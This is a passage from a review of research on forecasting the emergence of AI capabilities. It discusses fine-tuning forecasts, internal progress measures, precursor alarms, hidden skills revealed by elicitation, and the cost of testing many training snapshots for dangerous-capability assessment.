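Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to snapshots of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open model. They checked the forecasts against the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions, and counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of the observed starting point. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and CoLA tests the ability to tell whether sentences are grammatical.

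| Test | Error with all snapshots (nats) | Did the 90% interval include the observed point? | Longest successful lead, in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | No | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | Yes | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 0.064 | No | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | Yes | 1.9 times |

For a developer whose training compute quadruples every year, these leads range from under six months to about a year, which would often be enough time to warn of an ability before the next large model.

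The uncertainty estimates are less reliable than the forecasts. Two of the four intervals missed the observed point, and on CoLA the ability appeared in weaker models than the interval allowed, the more dangerous mistake for an assessor. The fits can also fail suddenly when some data is left out. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out the most advanced snapshot raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. Using only one of the two subsets of each size gave an error of 0.035 or 1.557 nats, depending on which one the researchers kept.

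A tolerance of 0.1 nats is also generous. In a separate forecast for LLaMA 2, Snell and colleagues estimated that 0.15 nats corresponded to an increase from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, 0.1 nats corresponds to a nearly threefold increase in size. If the conversion is similar for OpenLLaMA, a forecast could count as successful even if its error were larger than the leads on CoLA and CommonsenseQA.

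The LLaMA 2 forecast concerned APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16%. The 90% interval for the jump's starting point ran from about 250 to 500 billion parameters, or from 225 to 830 billion with a different statistical method. Nobody can check this forecast, because Meta didn't train a larger model in that series. The experiments do show that fine-tuning shifts the starting point on harder tasks too.

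This method would be difficult to apply to a long network attack. The most informative subsets often had only a few hundred examples, but recording 300 attacks of 20 hours each would take experts 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Fine-tuning on those recordings would also produce a model trained to attack networks. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be less effective when a model has to combine many skills, as an AI agent does.

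### Measuring a circuit before it works

Fine-tuning tests behaviour, so it can't detect a mechanism that is still too weak to affect any answer. Researchers can detect such a mechanism with a progress measure, a quantity they calculate from the network's internals that changes steadily while the mechanism forms.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, constructed two such measures for a small transformer that learned to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. They found that the trained network treats each number as an angle and adds by rotating around a circle at five "key frequencies", which determine how far each number turns. When they removed the corresponding directions from the network's final step, its loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 it would get by guessing.

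They then went back to earlier snapshots and calculated the loss in two ways: using only the key frequencies, and using everything except them.

| Stage | Training epochs | Loss with only the key frequencies | Training loss without them | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Forming the circuit | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
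| Removing memorised answers | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Level | Drops suddenly |

For 8,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the network relied increasingly on the general method, while its performance on unseen sums hardly changed. That performance improved suddenly only when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

However, the researchers could find the frequencies only from the finished network, so they could not have calculated either measure during that training run. They also say the measures don't predict when the improvement will come. For larger models, they suggest working out the whole mechanism, recognising parts of it by analogy with small models, or finding a measure that doesn't depend on the task.

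The local learning coefficient is one candidate for a general measure. It estimates how much a network's parameters can vary around their current values without raising the loss much. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, changes in this coefficient coincide with known developmental stages in transformers, but researchers have matched the two only after training. The review concludes that nearly all the evidence that internal changes can give early warning is retrospective.

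### An alarm tested on runs that never learn

A useful alarm must also stay silent when no new ability is coming. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this by including training runs in which induction could not develop. The alarm was the formation of a previous-token head, the part of the induction circuit that records which token came before each position.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the random seed. Between steps 5,650 and 7,400, the networks learned to continue repeated sequences. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, and its timing had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the arrival of the skill. A rule based on training loss gave the same correlation but only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected a change already in progress. The alarm never went off in ten runs on text without repetition or in five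 runs with one-layer networks.

Howe then froze the rule and tested it on new set-ups. The skill arrived within the predicted 300-step interval in all 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a different language. This is stronger evidence for the precursor than *The Kinetics of Training* provided, because Howe's tests were blind and included runs in which the skill never arrived.

The rule failed when the previous-token head was useful for something else. Howe designed a language in which knowing the previous token helped with ordinary prediction, then made induction impossible to learn. The head formed anyway, and the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs. A rule that also required early signs of copying gave no false alarms and a median warning of 1,900 steps.

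This failure matters for complex hazardous abilities. Most of the skills needed for a network attack also help with harmless text, so a model will learn them whether or not it ever learns to combine them into an attack. An alarm triggered by any one of these skills would often be false.

The warning time also depends on the training settings. Halving the learning rate or the number of examples per step more than doubled the time between the alarm and the skill's appearance. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the point where the skill appeared. If a skill appeared on day 60 of a training run that progressed at a constant rate, the alarm would come on about day 51. Nine days could be enough for a developer to pause training, but the alarm wouldn't help an outside assessor who sees only finished models.

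Howe's experiments on grokking also suggest caution about measures that require no knowledge of the task. One such measure seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed a confirmation test with criteria fixed in advance. It gave false alarms and had mostly been detecting changes that Howe had made to the training procedure. The successful alarms all involve small models and a skill whose precursor was already known.

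### Skills that prompts don't reveal

Sometimes a model has the complete mechanism for a skill, but ordinary prompts don't activate it. Park, Okawa and colleagues demonstrated this with small image generators in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024). They trained the models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested whether the models could produce small blue ones.

With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and the others never did. The researchers also tried two forms of elicitation. They either added the component for "blue" to the model's internal representation of the prompt or wrote a prompt asking for a stronger blue than they wanted. Both methods worked in every run from about step 6,000.

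To find out what changed between 6,000 and 8,000 steps, Park and colleagues inserted a finished model's prompt-processing module into earlier snapshots. With this module, snapshots could produce the right images from about the point in training when the other two methods began to work. The models had apparently learned to change colour and size separately, but not yet to connect that ability to the prompt.

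The gap can be much longer. In a test with photographs of celebrities, the model did not learn to produce women with hats from ordinary prompts in 2 million training steps. With interventions on its internal representation, accuracy rose at about 500,000 steps. An assessor who relied on ordinary prompts would have missed the ability for at least three quarters of the run.

Before the turning point, though, none of the methods worked. Park and colleagues contrast this with grokking, where internal measures improve gradually. In their models, even the hidden ability appeared suddenly. Elicitation would have failed at step 5,500 and succeeded at step 6,000. The models were also simple, and the researchers knew which concept to strengthen. Someone assessing a complex ability may not know this.

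### What a failed elicitation means

If a skill is present but hidden, good elicitation should reveal it before ordinary prompts do. If a part the skill depends on hasn't formed, elicitation won't reveal the skill, which could still appear suddenly once that part develops. The table shows how combining several tests could distinguish these cases.

| State of the model | Ordinary prompts | Elicitation | Separate tests of the parts |
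|---|---|---|---|
| The skill is complete but hidden | Fail | Succeeds with little training | All parts present |
| One part is weak or badly connected | Fail | May succeed with more training | All or most parts present |
| A necessary part is missing | Fail | Fails, unless training supplies the part | At least one part absent |

A failed attempt to elicit a skill is evidence that the current model lacks it, but the strength of that evidence depends on how reliably the method reveals hidden skills. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has a hidden skill. A failure lowers that chance to 17% if the method reveals hidden skills 80% of the time, but only to 38% if it reveals them 40% of the time.

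Assessors could estimate a method's success rate by trying it on models with deliberately hidden skills. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning can mask an ability that simple changes then restore. But this test might overestimate the success rate if skills that were never connected to prompts are harder to reveal.

The method used to draw out an ability matters as well as the effort. On MMLU, Snell and colleagues found that increasing the number of examples in the prompt from zero to five had no meaningful effect on when the ability appeared. Training an artificial prompt without changing the model's parameters didn't help either. But a rank-1 update, which is a very restricted change to the parameters, shifted when the ability appeared about as much as full fine-tuning did. An assessor who tries only better prompts could therefore miss an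 ability that a little training would reveal, though prompts with hundreds of examples might have more effect.

A failed elicitation is much weaker evidence about the next model than about the current one. It raises the probability that the current model lacks a part of the skill, in which case the skill could later appear without warning. Assessors can reasonably cite a failed elicitation to argue that the current model is safe to release, but not that its successor will be.

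Success can be ambiguous too, because fine-tuning may teach a skill instead of revealing it. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a phase change or brings out an ability that is already there. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites evidence that fine-tuning mainly strengthens existing circuits, which favours the second explanation. Assessors could check by fine-tuning an earlier snapshot on the same examples. If 100 examples produce the skill in the latest snapshot but not in one from halfway through training, the model must have learned something relevant in between.

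Assessors could also compare full fine-tuning with a simple classifier trained on the unchanged model's internal numbers. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses this comparison to separate what a model already represents about who did what to whom in a sentence from what it still has to learn. For a task with recognisable steps, assessors could look for quiet features like those that Naidu and colleagues found during plateaus. They would need to recheck each probe on every snapshot, since *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a probe trained on one snapshot works less well on another. Copying attention patterns from a later model into an earlier one, as Baherwani and colleagues did, can't provide advance warning because the later model must already have the skill.

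A model may also have a skill but use it so rarely that a small test misses it. Jones and colleagues, whose work the same review describes, estimate how likely each query in a sample is to produce a harmful response. The highest probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so they can be extrapolated to samples up to 1,000 times as large. Jones and colleagues applied the method to risks such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. It forecasts how an existing model will behave in wider use, so it can't predict a skill that has yet to form.

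### The cost of repeating the tests

Detecting a hidden skill before it becomes visible requires snapshots that are close enough together. In the experiment with circles, the hidden period lasted from about 6,000 to 8,000 steps, a factor of 1.33. To be sure of testing a snapshot from that period, assessors would need about eight for every tenfold increase in training, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. For Howe's alarm, where the factor is about 1.19, they would need 14. With snapshots a factor of two apart, they would catch the hidden period about 40% and the alarm period about 25% of the time.

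Testing many snapshots of a frontier model is affordable. AISI estimates that each attempt at the 32-step attack costs about $85, so ten attempts with each of 20 snapshots would cost about $17,000. Snell and colleagues' method needs more tests. With six snapshots, six amounts of data and two subsets of each size, there would be 72 fine-tuned models to test, and ten attempts with each would cost about $61,000, plus fine-tuning.

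Repeating pretraining with different seeds is far more expensive, since ten seeds cost ten times as much as one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a cheaper design, the forked run, in which researchers continue training several times from one snapshot, varying the data order or another source of randomness. Ten continuations from 80% of the way through training would cost as much as two full runs.

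Forked runs show only the variation that arises after the fork. Frankle and colleagues found that continuations from early snapshots could reach quite different solutions, while those from later snapshots usually reached closely related ones. So even if ten continuations from a late snapshot all lack a skill, a new run from the beginning might still acquire it.
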